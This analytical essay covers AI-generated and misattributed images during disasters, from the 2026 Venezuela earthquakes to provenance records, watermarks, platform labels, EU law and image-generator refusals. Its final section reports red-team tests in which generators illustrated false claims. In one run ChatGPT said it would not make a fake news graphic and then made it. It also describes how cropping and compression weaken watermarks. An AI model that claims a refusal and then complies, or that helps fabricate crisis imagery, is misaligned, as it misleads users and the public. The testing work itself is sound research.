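On the evening of 24 June 2026, an earthquake of magnitude 7.2 struck northern Venezuela, followed 39 seconds later by one of magnitude 7.5. The known death toll passed 900 within two days, according to Payne, and had reached 6,125 by 3 August. The coastal state of La Guaira was the worst hit of seven states, according to the UN refugee agency's report *Terremotos en Venezuela* (ACNUR, 2026).

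Official information was scarce and inconsistent. Espacio Público's *Opacidad institucional y derecho a la información* (2026) records that Delcy Rodríguez, the acting president, gave no figures for the dead, injured or missing on the first day. At the end of June the government put the number of missing people at 157. The UN put it at about 50,000, a citizens' register listed more than 29,000, and in August the governor of La Guaira gave a figure of 1,579. Someone looking for a relative could not tell from these numbers whether the authorities knew that the person was missing.

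Local news was scarce too. At least four radio stations in La Guaira had lost their premises or stopped working. Espacio Público also reports that four of the 23 people who answered its questionnaire for affected communities said officials had threatened to punish anyone who photographed collapsed buildings, for example by taking away subsidised food. The group warns that its survey is not representative, but if the answers are accurate, officials were making real pictures scarcer when demand for them was highest.

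Cazadores de Fake News called the result the largest episode of information disorder it had documented. People spread claims about missing children, corruption, collapsed buildings and where aid and rescue teams had gone. Ten days after the earthquakes, the organization judged most of the false content did not appear to come from coordinated campaigns. It compared the episode to the child abduction rumors it had recorded every year from 2020 to 2024, which spread because people were worried about children.

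This judgment is valuable because it comes from people who were checking the claims as they appeared. But "spontaneous" means only that nobody had proved any coordination, not that people meant well, and the organisation's examples include users who invented stories to damage the government. The statement gives no counts and does not mention AI, so we can't tell from it how many synthetic images circulated or how many of the people sharing them believed them. The government, meanwhile, was putting "fake" stamps on claims it disputed.

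The clearest effect came from a false tsunami alert. Residents of La Guaira passed it to one another, and people fled in desperation until local fact-checkers and the authorities debunked it. The alert may have seemed plausible because a real one was in force in the Dominican Republic. Dominican Today's *Tsunami alert lifted for Dominican Republic’s southern coast* (2026) reports that the country warned people on that coast to move away from the sea, then lifted the alert once the danger had passed. As in Port Jervis in 1955, frightened people acted on a short, believable warning. Cazadores de Fake News does not mention any picture with the alert, and people may well have fled without one.

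Much of the footage falsely presented as showing Venezuela's earthquakes was old. Briceño (2026), in *Fact-checking 5 videos that falsely depict scenes from Venezuela’s earthquakes*, traced one video of a falling building to a 2023 demolition in Turkey and another to that year's earthquakes there. A video of a mother shielding her child had been on Instagram since 2025, and a simulated collision of two towers came from a video game. Briceño does not describe any of the clips as AI-generated.

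AI probably produced at least one sympathetic picture, of a golden retriever lying against a sleeping boy in the rubble. The caption named them Max and Mateo and said the dog had kept the boy warm. DigitEYE India's *Did a dog named Max save a boy, Mateo* found no credible report of either, so the story is unsupported however the picture was made. It judged the picture to be AI-generated based on a single detector, which is weak evidence.

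False good news can hurt people. According to Briceño, posts on 28 June announced that rescuers had pulled a missing boy alive from a building in La Guaira and that his parents had confirmed it. Many of those who shared the story were presumably glad for his mother, who had to tell people that he was still missing and that the rescuers had found an adult's body.

### Posts made for attention

People who want an audience supply a lot of the fake material that well-meaning people share. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, the new version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had been out for about a month. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* reports that many fake videos of the storm still had Sora's visible watermark and that TikTok removed at least two dozen. Some posters presented fakes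 as authentic. Others may only have been trying out a new tool, but the report does not establish their motives.

Officials and fact-checkers have been more definite about motive in later cases. In July 2026, Chinese officials said that people were making fake flood and storm videos to gain followers, and that the videos had caused panic, according to Haberler's *Çin'de sahte AI felaket videoları endişesi* (2026). That month, Vargas described similar clips from Venezuela and China as engagement bait. After the Nepal floods in August, Atkinson wrote in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* that people were exploiting the disaster for clicks. These are outsiders' judgments of motive, but plausible ones.

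Attention-seekers can work very fast and in bulk. Borkotoky (2026) reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that a debris flow reached the valley floor in Nepal at about half past eight in the morning, and the first video misattributed to it was online by lunchtime. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI material in their TikTok results. Such an account can post a hundred clips without knowing which ones viewers will like.

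When a viewer who believes one of these clips forwards it, the clip becomes more credible to people who trust that viewer. Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) describes viral AI videos that showed alarming weather alerts for a single American state. Someone with parents in that state has a good reason to forward the alert at once, and the parents trust their child even though they have never heard of the account. Forwarding the clip also brings the account more views, which may encourage its owner to make another.

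Fakes that reassure people could be more dangerous than fakes that alarm them. The Weather Network reported that some of the Melissa videos appeared to show people swimming and playing in the streets as the storm approached. Someone who believed one was real and shared it to calm a worried friend might have persuaded the friend to stay at home instead of evacuating.

### Evidence of harm

The firmest evidence of measurable harm comes from the fake picture of the Lancaster railway bridge. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped services for about an hour and a half to inspect the bridge, delaying 32 passenger and freight trains, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

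In a BBC report that the forum user defrost quoted, the railway expert Tony Miles said most trains at that hour were freight and sleeper services, so few passengers may have suffered. He was more concerned that the call-out could disrupt the inspection team's other work for days.

AI was not essential to this harm. In *Railways*, a written answer in Parliament, the minister Hendy (2025) explains that Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. A hoax call could have stopped the same trains, though the picture's maker needed less nerve than a hoax caller and may not have expected the railway to see it. The case clearly shows the harm a synthetic image can cause, but according to CMS nobody had opened a formal investigation two weeks later, so it is no evidence about whether well-meaning people cause such harm.

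There is also solid evidence of harm to people wrongly accused by strangers, such as the two men named Steve Grove after the Minneapolis shooting. Many of their accusers probably believed they were helping to identify a killer.

Scam attempts are better documented than losses. Swindlers used the picture of the Greek rescuer and the buried boy to ask for money. SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026) reports scams alongside the fake images of the August 2026 floods. None of these accounts establishes how much money people lost or whether a synthetic picture brought in more than a stolen photograph would have. In Venezuela, according to Cazadores de Fake News, swindlers exploited vague official announcements about aid to run phishing campaigns, which trick people into handing over personal details. Clearer announcements would have made that fraud harder.

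People sometimes dismiss real pictures as fake. During Hurricane Melissa, some viewers doubted an authentic video from the US Air Force's "Hurricane Hunters", who fly into storms to measure them. The Weather Network attributed their doubts to the AI videos circulating at the time. That explanation is reasonable, though people were suspicious of spectacular footage long before image generators existed. This single case cannot show how common the problem is. Such doubt is more dangerous for residents than for viewers in other countries, because a resident who dismisses real footage of a rising river may stay too long.

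The claim that synthetic images bury useful updates, which appears in The Weather Network's headline, is the most widely repeated and the least well supported. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* lists related dangers, including misdirected resources, delayed responses and unnecessary evacuations. It was prompted by a British Columbia Wildfire Service warning about fake wildfire images, which some commenters had taken for real. These effects are all possible, but neither article measures them. Researchers could count the official updates among the top search results every hour as a storm approached to see whether fakes were displacing them. They would still have to ask residents whether they had missed a warning as a result.

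### Evidence of benefit

Some synthetic images may do more good than harm. A tribute such as Kotridis's picture of the rescuer costs almost nothing to make and gives people a way to express gratitude. Depicting an imaginary victim also protects privacy, since a photograph of a real child under rubble can expose that child to millions of strangers. A picture that moves people may also lead some of them to donate. When Madonna posted Kotridis's picture, she recommended a Turkish aid group to almost 19 million followers. If one in 10,000 had given ten dollars, the group would have received about $19,000.

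That sum is hypothetical, and any real donations would be hard to credit to the synthetic picture, because Madonna's recommendation might have been enough without it. The huge audience for "All Eyes on Rafah" is better evidence that a synthetic image can attract attention, but it doesn't show that the attention helped the people the image represents.

It is still unclear whether such images increase donations. The closest evidence is Bünzli and Eppler's experiment on climate appeals, which found no clear benefit from a labelled AI picture but did not involve donations. Researchers could test this directly by showing randomly chosen groups the same disaster appeal with no picture, a real photograph, a labelled synthetic picture or an unlabelled one, and then counting the donations. They should also tell the last group that the picture was synthetic and ask them to give again, because a charity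 that gains a donation this way may later lose a regular donor.

Even if synthetic pictures raise money, they are worth their risks only where real ones would not work as well. In Venezuela, people who wanted to celebrate a heroic dog could have chosen a real one instead of Max. A search dog named Tsunami had helped save 25 people, according to a CNN report cited by DigitEYE India.

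## Provenance records and AI labels

When fact-checkers judged the picture of Max the dog to be AI-generated, their only evidence was one detector's estimate. An image file can contain better evidence. Many image generators attach a provenance record, which describes how someone made or edited the picture, or hide a watermark in the pixels. A platform that finds either signal can show viewers an AI label.

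In the flooded town, a resident asks an image generator to draw the market square under water and posts the result as an illustration. A neighbour takes a screenshot and sends it to an aunt, who posts it on another platform as a photograph from that night. Any AI label on the resident's post probably won't appear on the aunt's.

### Signing and checking a C2PA record

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for signed provenance records, which users see as Content Credentials. When an image generator that uses the standard creates an image, its software adds a statement that an AI model made it. The software then computes a hash, a number that depends on every part of the image, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key.

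A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the picture has four pixels, with brightnesses of 100, 40, 160 and 38. The software adds them up, divides the total of 338 by 55 and keeps the remainder, 8, as the hash. The company's secret key is 27 and its public key is 3. Writing "mod 55" for the remainder after dividing by 55:

Signing: 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2

Checking: 2³ mod 55 = 8

Anyone can cube the signature, get 8 and compare it with the hash of the file they received. If somebody has brightened the last pixel to 39, the hash becomes 9 and the check fails. With numbers this small, a forger could easily work out the secret key, and many different pictures would have the same hash. Real systems use far longer numbers and much better hashes.

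The person checking also has to know whose key it is. A certificate links the key to the company. An organisation that vouches for the company's identity issues the certificate, and the software checks whether that organisation is on its list of trusted issuers. If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry.

A valid provenance record is good evidence of where a file came from, but Wu and colleagues point out that it cannot establish that the pictured event took place. A genuine photograph of a flood, signed by the camera that took it, could still have the wrong date or town in its caption. A missing record is weak evidence of anything, because most old photographs never had one.

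### Finding a watermark in the pixels

A C2PA record is extra data in the file, whereas a watermark is a change to the picture. In one simple design, the company keeps a secret pattern that gives every pixel a value of +1 or −1. Its software brightens the first kind by 2 and darkens the second kind by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for anyone to notice. A detector that has the pattern then computes:

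score = average of (pattern value × the pixel's difference from average brightness)

In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out. If the picture has 10,000 pixels and their brightness typically varies by 50, chance moves the score by about 50 / √10,000, or 0.5, above or below zero. In a marked picture, every pixel adds 2, so the score should be close to 2. A cutoff of 1.5 would catch about 84% of marked pictures and wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 740.

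If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, only 2,500 pixels remain and the chance variation doubles to 1. To keep false alarms as rare as before, the company must raise the cutoff to 3, and the detector catches only about 16% of marked pictures. Added grain and heavy compression also weaken the pattern, and fact-checkers suspected this had happened to one picture of Maduro's arrest.

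Real pictures have millions of pixels, which gives a detector much more data. Commercial watermarks such as Google's SynthID also use trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. But a detector finds only the watermarks it was built for. Google has therefore been working on SynthID with other companies, including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

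### From a hidden signal to a visible label

When the resident uploads the drawing, the platform's software can look for these signals. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the published rules of four platforms in August 2026. TikTok and YouTube say they look for C2PA records and for traces of their own AI tools. Instagram refers to industry-standard AI signals without listing them, and X names no method. YouTube also introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 but has not explained how it works.

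Automatic labels can be wrong, and in a disaster a wrong label on a survivor's video could lead neighbours to ignore a real danger. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal system applied, though not one based on a more reliable signal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal to people whose own work had been labelled as AI by mistake.

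The resident can also disclose the use of AI by choosing the platform's label or writing a caption. Self-disclosure works with any tool and needs no hidden signal, but it depends on the resident's honesty. A caption can also explain why someone made an image, which a technical record or a bare "AI-generated" label normally leaves out. Kotridis, for example, explained that he had made his picture of the Greek rescuer to honour colleagues.

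Not all platforms require creators to label realistic AI-generated images. Instagram requires labels on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not on still images, so the resident could post the drawing there unlabeled without breaking any rule. X offers a label but does not require creators to use it. TikTok requires creators to disclose realistic scenes, which they can do with a clear caption, watermark or sticker.

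Some labels are also hard to find. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. The rest appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Someone scrolling for news of the bridge is unlikely to look there.

### Where the signal gets lost

The neighbour who takes a screenshot unintentionally leaves the C2PA record behind, because a screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen. Uploading a file can also remove the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original provenance signals, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect.

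| What happens to the drawing | C2PA record | Watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident saves it from the generator | Present | Present, if the company adds one | None yet |
| The resident uploads it | The platform can read it, but often strips it from the copy it serves | Usually survives | Appears if the platform recognises a signal or the resident adds one |
| The neighbour takes a screenshot of the picture | Lost | May survive in weaker form | Left behind, unless it is inside the screenshot |
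| The aunt posts the screenshot elsewhere | Absent | May still be there | Appears only if the new platform can detect what remains |

Platforms could repair part of this chain by attaching a new provenance record whenever they apply a label. This would help when a viewer downloads the drawing and uploads it elsewhere, but not when a viewer takes a screenshot. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently attached a new record in the downloaded files.

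### How often labels appear

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the platforms under easy conditions on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded the files without removing any machine-readable signals. Free checking tools could find such signals in 15 of the 17 files. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). TikTok labelled neither file from OpenAI's tools, although those tools attach C2PA records and TikTok says it reads them.

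To examine what users see, Rijsbosch and colleagues also drew a random sample of 500 from 10,722 posts collected in late August and judged by eye which were synthetic. They had found 400 of the 500 by searching for words on risky subjects, such as "flood", "war" and "Trump". Those 400 included 43 deepfakes, which the researchers defined as realistic synthetic or manipulated pictures that viewers could take for authentic, whatever their maker intended. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform label. With so few posts, the true labelling rate for such material could plausibly be between a fifth and nearly a half.

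The untouched test files did better than the real posts, as one would expect if ordinary handling removes signals. But the two sets also came from different tools, so handling may not explain the whole gap. The researchers' visual checks also missed some cases, since five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI turned out to have an AI label.

Earlier audits found even fewer labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise two audits by Stanusch and colleagues, one by Kuipers, and one by Mantzarlis for the publication Indicator.

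| Audit | Material | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in top results for ordinary hashtags | About half on TikTok; under a quarter on Instagram |
| Stanusch and colleagues, August 2025 | Posts by automated AI accounts | Under half on TikTok |
| Kuipers, 2025 | Videos with AI hashtags | 52% on YouTube; 38% on TikTok |
| Mantzarlis, 2026 | Test uploads from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | About 50% on YouTube; a third on TikTok; 14% on Instagram |
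| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Test uploads from ten AI tools | 82% on Instagram; 63% on YouTube; 59% on TikTok; 41% on X |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes found with words such as "flood" | 33% across four platforms |

The methods differ too much to measure an exact trend, but labelling on Instagram does seem to have improved. Its parent company, Meta, announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*), long before Mantzarlis's audit found the low figure. Platforms also now do much of the labelling that creators used to do. In the August 2025 audit, TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts, while creators had labelled 30% and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%. A year later, creators applied only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

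### A label does not settle whether the event happened

Chinese police put the publisher of the Chongqing bridge video in administrative detention, which they can impose without a trial, even though the publisher had disclosed that the video was AI-generated. Drawing on reports by CCTV and People's Daily, Wu and colleagues use the case to separate how a picture was made from whether the event in it took place, two questions that people easily confuse.

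| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| *Someone made the picture with AI* | The clip of the Jiangsu bridge collapse | The Chongqing bridge video |
| *A camera recorded the picture* | The FBI's surveillance pictures of the man it was seeking | A 2023 demolition in Turkey, posted as earthquake damage in Venezuela |

An AI label can tell viewers that a picture was made with AI, but not whether the event it shows happened, which is what people mostly need to know during an emergency. A viewer who read the label on the Chongqing video correctly could still have believed that a bridge had fallen and that the video was a reconstruction. That belief would have been understandable, since Chinese official media used AI to reconstruct the 2026 mudslides.

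In the Jiangsu case, a viewer might make the opposite mistake and conclude from an AI label that the bridge was still standing. For the drawing of the flooded square, a label such as "AI illustration; the council has confirmed flooding in the market" would prevent both mistakes. Someone has to check the second half with the council, because software cannot determine it from the file.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

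The wording of a label affects what viewers do with a post. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises experiments in which Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about a post's AI origin with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings about harm, with or without the AI origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

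Platforms have to choose between an origin label, which they can apply automatically within seconds, and a warning that a post is misleading, which requires someone to judge the claim. Responders often can't make that judgment in the first hours of an emergency, which is why Spiro and Starbird prefer the term "rumors".

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read an article about universal basic income, and a randomly chosen group saw a disclaimer that ChatGPT had written it. The disclaimer lowered their confidence in the article's accuracy but had limited effects on their wider attitudes. The experiment used text on a policy question, so it is only indirect evidence about how labels affect people who see crisis images.

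Viewers may take an "AI" label to mean more than the maker intended. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, Altay and Gilardi linked people's scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. Li and Lu found that people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the news organisation said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave a simple disclaimer, but they still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. A charity that generates an image of a child to protect a real child's privacy should therefore explain why, though the explanation may not restore all the trust it loses.

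Deepfake videos still have some influence on viewers who accept a warning about them. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky studied viewers who received such warnings. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched people appear to confess to crimes or moral offences. Despite the warnings, many participants still used the confession to judge the person's guilt.

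A separate study of deepfakes of politicians, reported by PsyPost, found that fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage largely faded within a week, but that is a long time in an emergency, when people may decide within minutes whether to leave home.

Both studies concern accusations against a person. There is less reason to think that a labelled picture of a collapsed bridge would keep people off a bridge they could see standing. The feeling an image produces may be harder to undo. Bünzli and Eppler's labelled disaster pictures aroused about as much fear and sadness as unlabelled ones, so a label takes little away from a picture shared for its emotional force.

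### How labels change trust in unlabelled pictures

Labels also affect how people judge pictures that don't have them. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues described an *implied truth effect*, in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people find false headlines without warnings more believable. People seemed to assume that somebody had checked those headlines too.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found a similar problem with AI labels on images. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures. Participants were using the label to judge whether the claim was true, which it did not indicate.

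This side effect could be large in a disaster, when many misleading pictures are real photographs with false captions. If AI labels make viewers less suspicious of those photographs, that offsets some of the benefit of catching synthetic pictures.

The August 2026 audit gives a rough idea of how far to trust an unlabelled picture. Of the 400 posts on risky subjects, 43 (about 11%) were deepfakes. Excluding the labelled ones leaves 29 deepfakes among fewer than 400 posts, or about 8%. A missing label should therefore make a viewer only slightly less suspicious.

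If platforms labelled 95% of the deepfakes instead of a third, only about two would remain unlabelled, and a post without a label would have less than a 1% chance of being a deepfake. Viewers could then reasonably rely on missing labels to rule out deepfakes, though not false captions. That reliance would make the few unlabelled deepfakes more convincing.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to add machine-readable marks to their output. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to visibly disclose deepfakes. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, but that extension has now expired. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the extension came from the Digital Omnibus,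 a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June.

A deepfake under the Act is AI content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, whatever the maker's intention. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, official guidance extends "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented child under rubble can count. Cropping and colour correction do not make a picture a deepfake, but inserting objects or altering faces may. If sharpening a photograph of a suspect added a watch he had not been wearing, the result would probably qualify.

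However, the disclosure duty does not cover most of the well-meaning people who make and share these pictures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt individuals who make deepfakes in a personal, non-professional capacity and post them on social media. The resident who generated the picture of the flooded square is therefore exempt, and so is the aunt, because she never used the AI system.

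Someone who regularly earns money from AI disaster clips is acting professionally and must disclose that the clips are AI-generated. A broadcaster must do the same for any reconstruction it generates with AI. If it only shows someone else's synthetic picture, it is not a deployer of the AI system, but the Commission encourages such organisations to tell their audiences, and other laws may require them to. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

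The Act does not treat a platform as a deployer merely because it distributes users' pictures. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels as one way to do so, but does not make them compulsory. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this law covers manipulated pictures however they were made. Its labels could therefore apply to the video-game towers that people passed off as Venezuelan, which a rule about AI would not cover.

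The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how companies can meet the Article 50 duties. One section covers marking and detecting AI content, and the other covers visible labels and offers an optional EU icon. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, including Google, Meta and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's list of signatories did not include xAI, which makes Grok, or Midjourney, whose generator Kotridis used. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show by other means that their marking is adequate.

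China's 2022 rules on deepfakes made platforms responsible for clearly labelling AI-created material, Sixth Tone reports. Further measures, in force since September 2025, cover generation services as well as distributors, and require explicit labels that people can see and implicit ones that software can read. The Chongqing case shows that following these rules does not protect someone who invents an emergency.

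### Who responds to a label

The four questions from the start give different answers for different actors.

| Actor | Does a label reach them? | Will they cooperate? | Does it meet the wish for information? | What can it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-maker | Usually, at creation or upload | Usually | Viewers learn that the picture is an illustration | Viewers may doubt a true message |
| Sincere sharer | Only if a signal survived earlier copying | Yes, but may lose the signal by accident | It answers "is this a photograph?" but not "what happened?" | Unlabelled fakes may seem more credible |
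| Indifferent sharer | Often, but they may already know | May leave the label on and share anyway | They may not be looking for news | Little, beyond possible annoyance |
| Attention-seeker | Automatically, if a signal remains | Only while the label does not reduce their audience | It offers no replacement for the fake | Honest creators may lose views too |
| Deliberate deceiver | They can often avoid it | No | No | A missing label may help them |

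Labels seem to suit open-makers best, because these people have already decided to be honest. Rijsbosch and colleagues found much higher labelling rates among deepfakes whose posts contained words such as "aigenerated" than among those on risky subjects. The most natural explanation is that people who mention AI in a caption are also willing to label the picture, or at least don't remove the signals that identify it as AI-generated. But platforms may use such words to decide what to label, which would produce the same pattern.

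But open-makers might leave a label off because they want more people to see their work, such as a tribute. The evidence that labels reduce engagement is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite recent research in which engagement fell for AI-labelled posts, but Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels had little effect on people's stated intentions. A platform could reduce the temptation by offering labels such as "tribute" or "reconstruction" alongside "AI-generated", which would also give viewers more useful information.

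Sincere sharers have even less reason to remove a label, since they want to pass on something true, but the way they share images removes it anyway. The aunt received a screenshot that no longer carried the label. If the picture itself had contained a written label that a screenshot would capture and a crop could not easily cut off, she would have seen it. A discreet mark in a corner is less effective. Of the 31 synthetic posts in the audit with a visible AI disclosure inside the picture, 14 had only a small Gemini sign at the bottom right, which many viewers would not recognise.

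Indifferent sharers either already know what a label would add or don't want to know. Amy Kremer's critics had already told her that the image of the girl with the puppy was AI-generated, so a platform label would have given her no new information. It would still have helped her followers, some of whom presumably took the girl for a real survivor. A label on an indifferent sharer's post should therefore be judged by what the audience believes after seeing it, even if it doesn't reduce sharing.

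People who set out to deceive can remove the signals that labels rely on, or use tools that never add them. Some generators run on a user's own computer, where no company can require a mark. Labels can still catch careless deceivers, and watermark checks have exposed some fakes that their makers thought convincing. Fakes by more skilled deceivers will be over-represented among unlabelled pictures, which viewers are least likely to suspect.

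## Refusals by image generators

When an image generator refuses a request, no picture is made, whereas a label can only help once a picture exists. A refusal also comes before anyone has written a caption, so the company that runs the generator has to judge the request without knowing how people will use the picture.

### What the company can check

When someone asks an image generator for a crisis scene, the company behind it can examine the written request, any uploaded pictures, the earlier conversation and the account's history. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a generator launched in September 2026, describes three checks. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before generation begins. A monitoring model then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Companies can also restrict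 accounts. Wu and colleagues note that xAI has introduced an identifier that helps it trace abusive requests from developers' apps.

None of these checks covers the caption someone later adds on another company's platform, or the people who read it. Three requests from the flooded town show how much this matters.

| Who asks | The request | Caption on the finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| The council's safety officer, for a preparedness poster | "Realistic photo of our market square under a metre of water at night, firefighters carrying a child to a boat" | "Could you get out in time? Pack a bag today." |
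| A volunteer who wants to thank the crews | "Realistic night photo of firefighters carrying a child to a boat across our flooded market square" | "I made this picture to thank our firefighters." |
| The man who wants the mayor out | "Our market square a metre under water, firefighters carrying a child to a boat, night, realistic photo" | "Taken an hour ago. The mayor said we were safe." |

Any of the three pictures would suit any of the captions. The software could ask what the picture is for, but the man who wants the mayor out can say he is making a poster. Some requests contain a clue, as Ian Weber's did when he asked for a grainy photo of Maduro's arrest, but people who know the company looks for clues can leave them out.

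A company that could judge intent perfectly would approve the volunteer's request, because the volunteer is honest. The picture could still be shared without its caption and mislead people, as happened with Kotridis's tribute.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's system card warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events", and states that such images violate OpenAI's policies. It does not define "sensitive", so a reader cannot tell whether a realistic picture of a recent flood would qualify. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) is more specific about deception, stating that users may not "defraud, scam, or mislead others" or hide the use of AI. If Weber had used an OpenAI tool, cropping out its mark would probably have broken the rule against hiding AI use.

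The same guidance forbids editing a picture of a real person without their explicit consent. Read literally, this rules out sharpening a surveillance picture of a murder suspect. Public figures get weaker protection, because the generator could depict many of them unless they opted out. OpenAI also prohibits content that promotes violence or glorifies terrorism, but a picture of a bombed street need not do either.

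*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that Google's general policy forbids "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities", with examples that depend on whether the user acts "in order to deceive". According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Midjourney tells users not to generate images to spread misinformation or to intentionally mislead recipients. Because these rules depend heavily on the user's purpose, they give a company good grounds for suspending someone whose hoax has been discovered, but they are much less useful for software that must decide within seconds whether to generate an image of a flood.

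Rules about subjects are easier to automate, but they can fail too, as Google Earth's did. Brumfiel reports that Google said it prevented image creation "on harmful topics". 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* quotes a tester who used one-sentence requests to put refugees near the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a fatal crash on a street in Amsterdam. The Federation of American Scientists observed that a fake missile base takes no longer to make than a fake property development. Google withdrew the tool while it worked on "stronger guardrails", as quoted by Axios. This stopped these fakes but also shut out the professionals who used the tool well.

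### How often the tools produce false news

Testers usually ask a generator to illustrate a claim they know to be false. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) got election disinformation from four tools in 41% of 160 attempts. Several later tests found higher rates. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tried 20 false news claims on the video generator Sora 2 and got videos for 16, including 11 at the first attempt. One of the four claims Sora refused was that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters, yet it made a video of immigration officers detaining a toddler, and Rubinson and Chomnalez found no clear reason for the difference. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that other researchers used Sora to make videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, despite its rules on violence. OpenAI has since closed Sora, which has been unavailable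 since 26 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026).

In December 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims, and it illustrated all 30 at the first attempt. For three claims, it added convincing details they had not requested, such as a real news presenter. A user who asks for a news report about a flood could likewise get a named reporter at the scene without intending to impersonate anyone.

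Companies' image generators differ in what they refuse to make. In a NewsGuard test of three generators, Grok Imagine made fake photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with all five politicians requested, while Google's Gemini declined to show him with Donald Trump, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026). In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to put eight false claims into fake news posts. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that Meta AI refused to include the false claims, and that Microsoft's Copilot added a small AI label every time. In one run ChatGPT said it could not help with such a graphic, then generated it anyway.

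The largest test, *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 false claims, a hundred of them about disasters and accidents. The researchers wrote requests for each claim in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a phone alert and a documentary photograph, and gave all 10,000 requests to four generators. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for an image that conveyed the claim fully and accurately, counted as a success. The researchers also asked the generators directly whether the claims were false, and tried adding an instruction to check the claim before drawing it.

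| Generator | Recognised the claim as false when asked | Fully conveyed it, all formats | Fully conveyed it, documentary photograph | Attempts stopped when told to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 100% | 77.0% | 23.9% | 76.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 100% | 55.8% | 17.5% | 93.0% |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 (xAI) | 58.4% | 89.4% | 74.6% | 35.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 45.9% | 73.2% | 23.0% | 68.4% |

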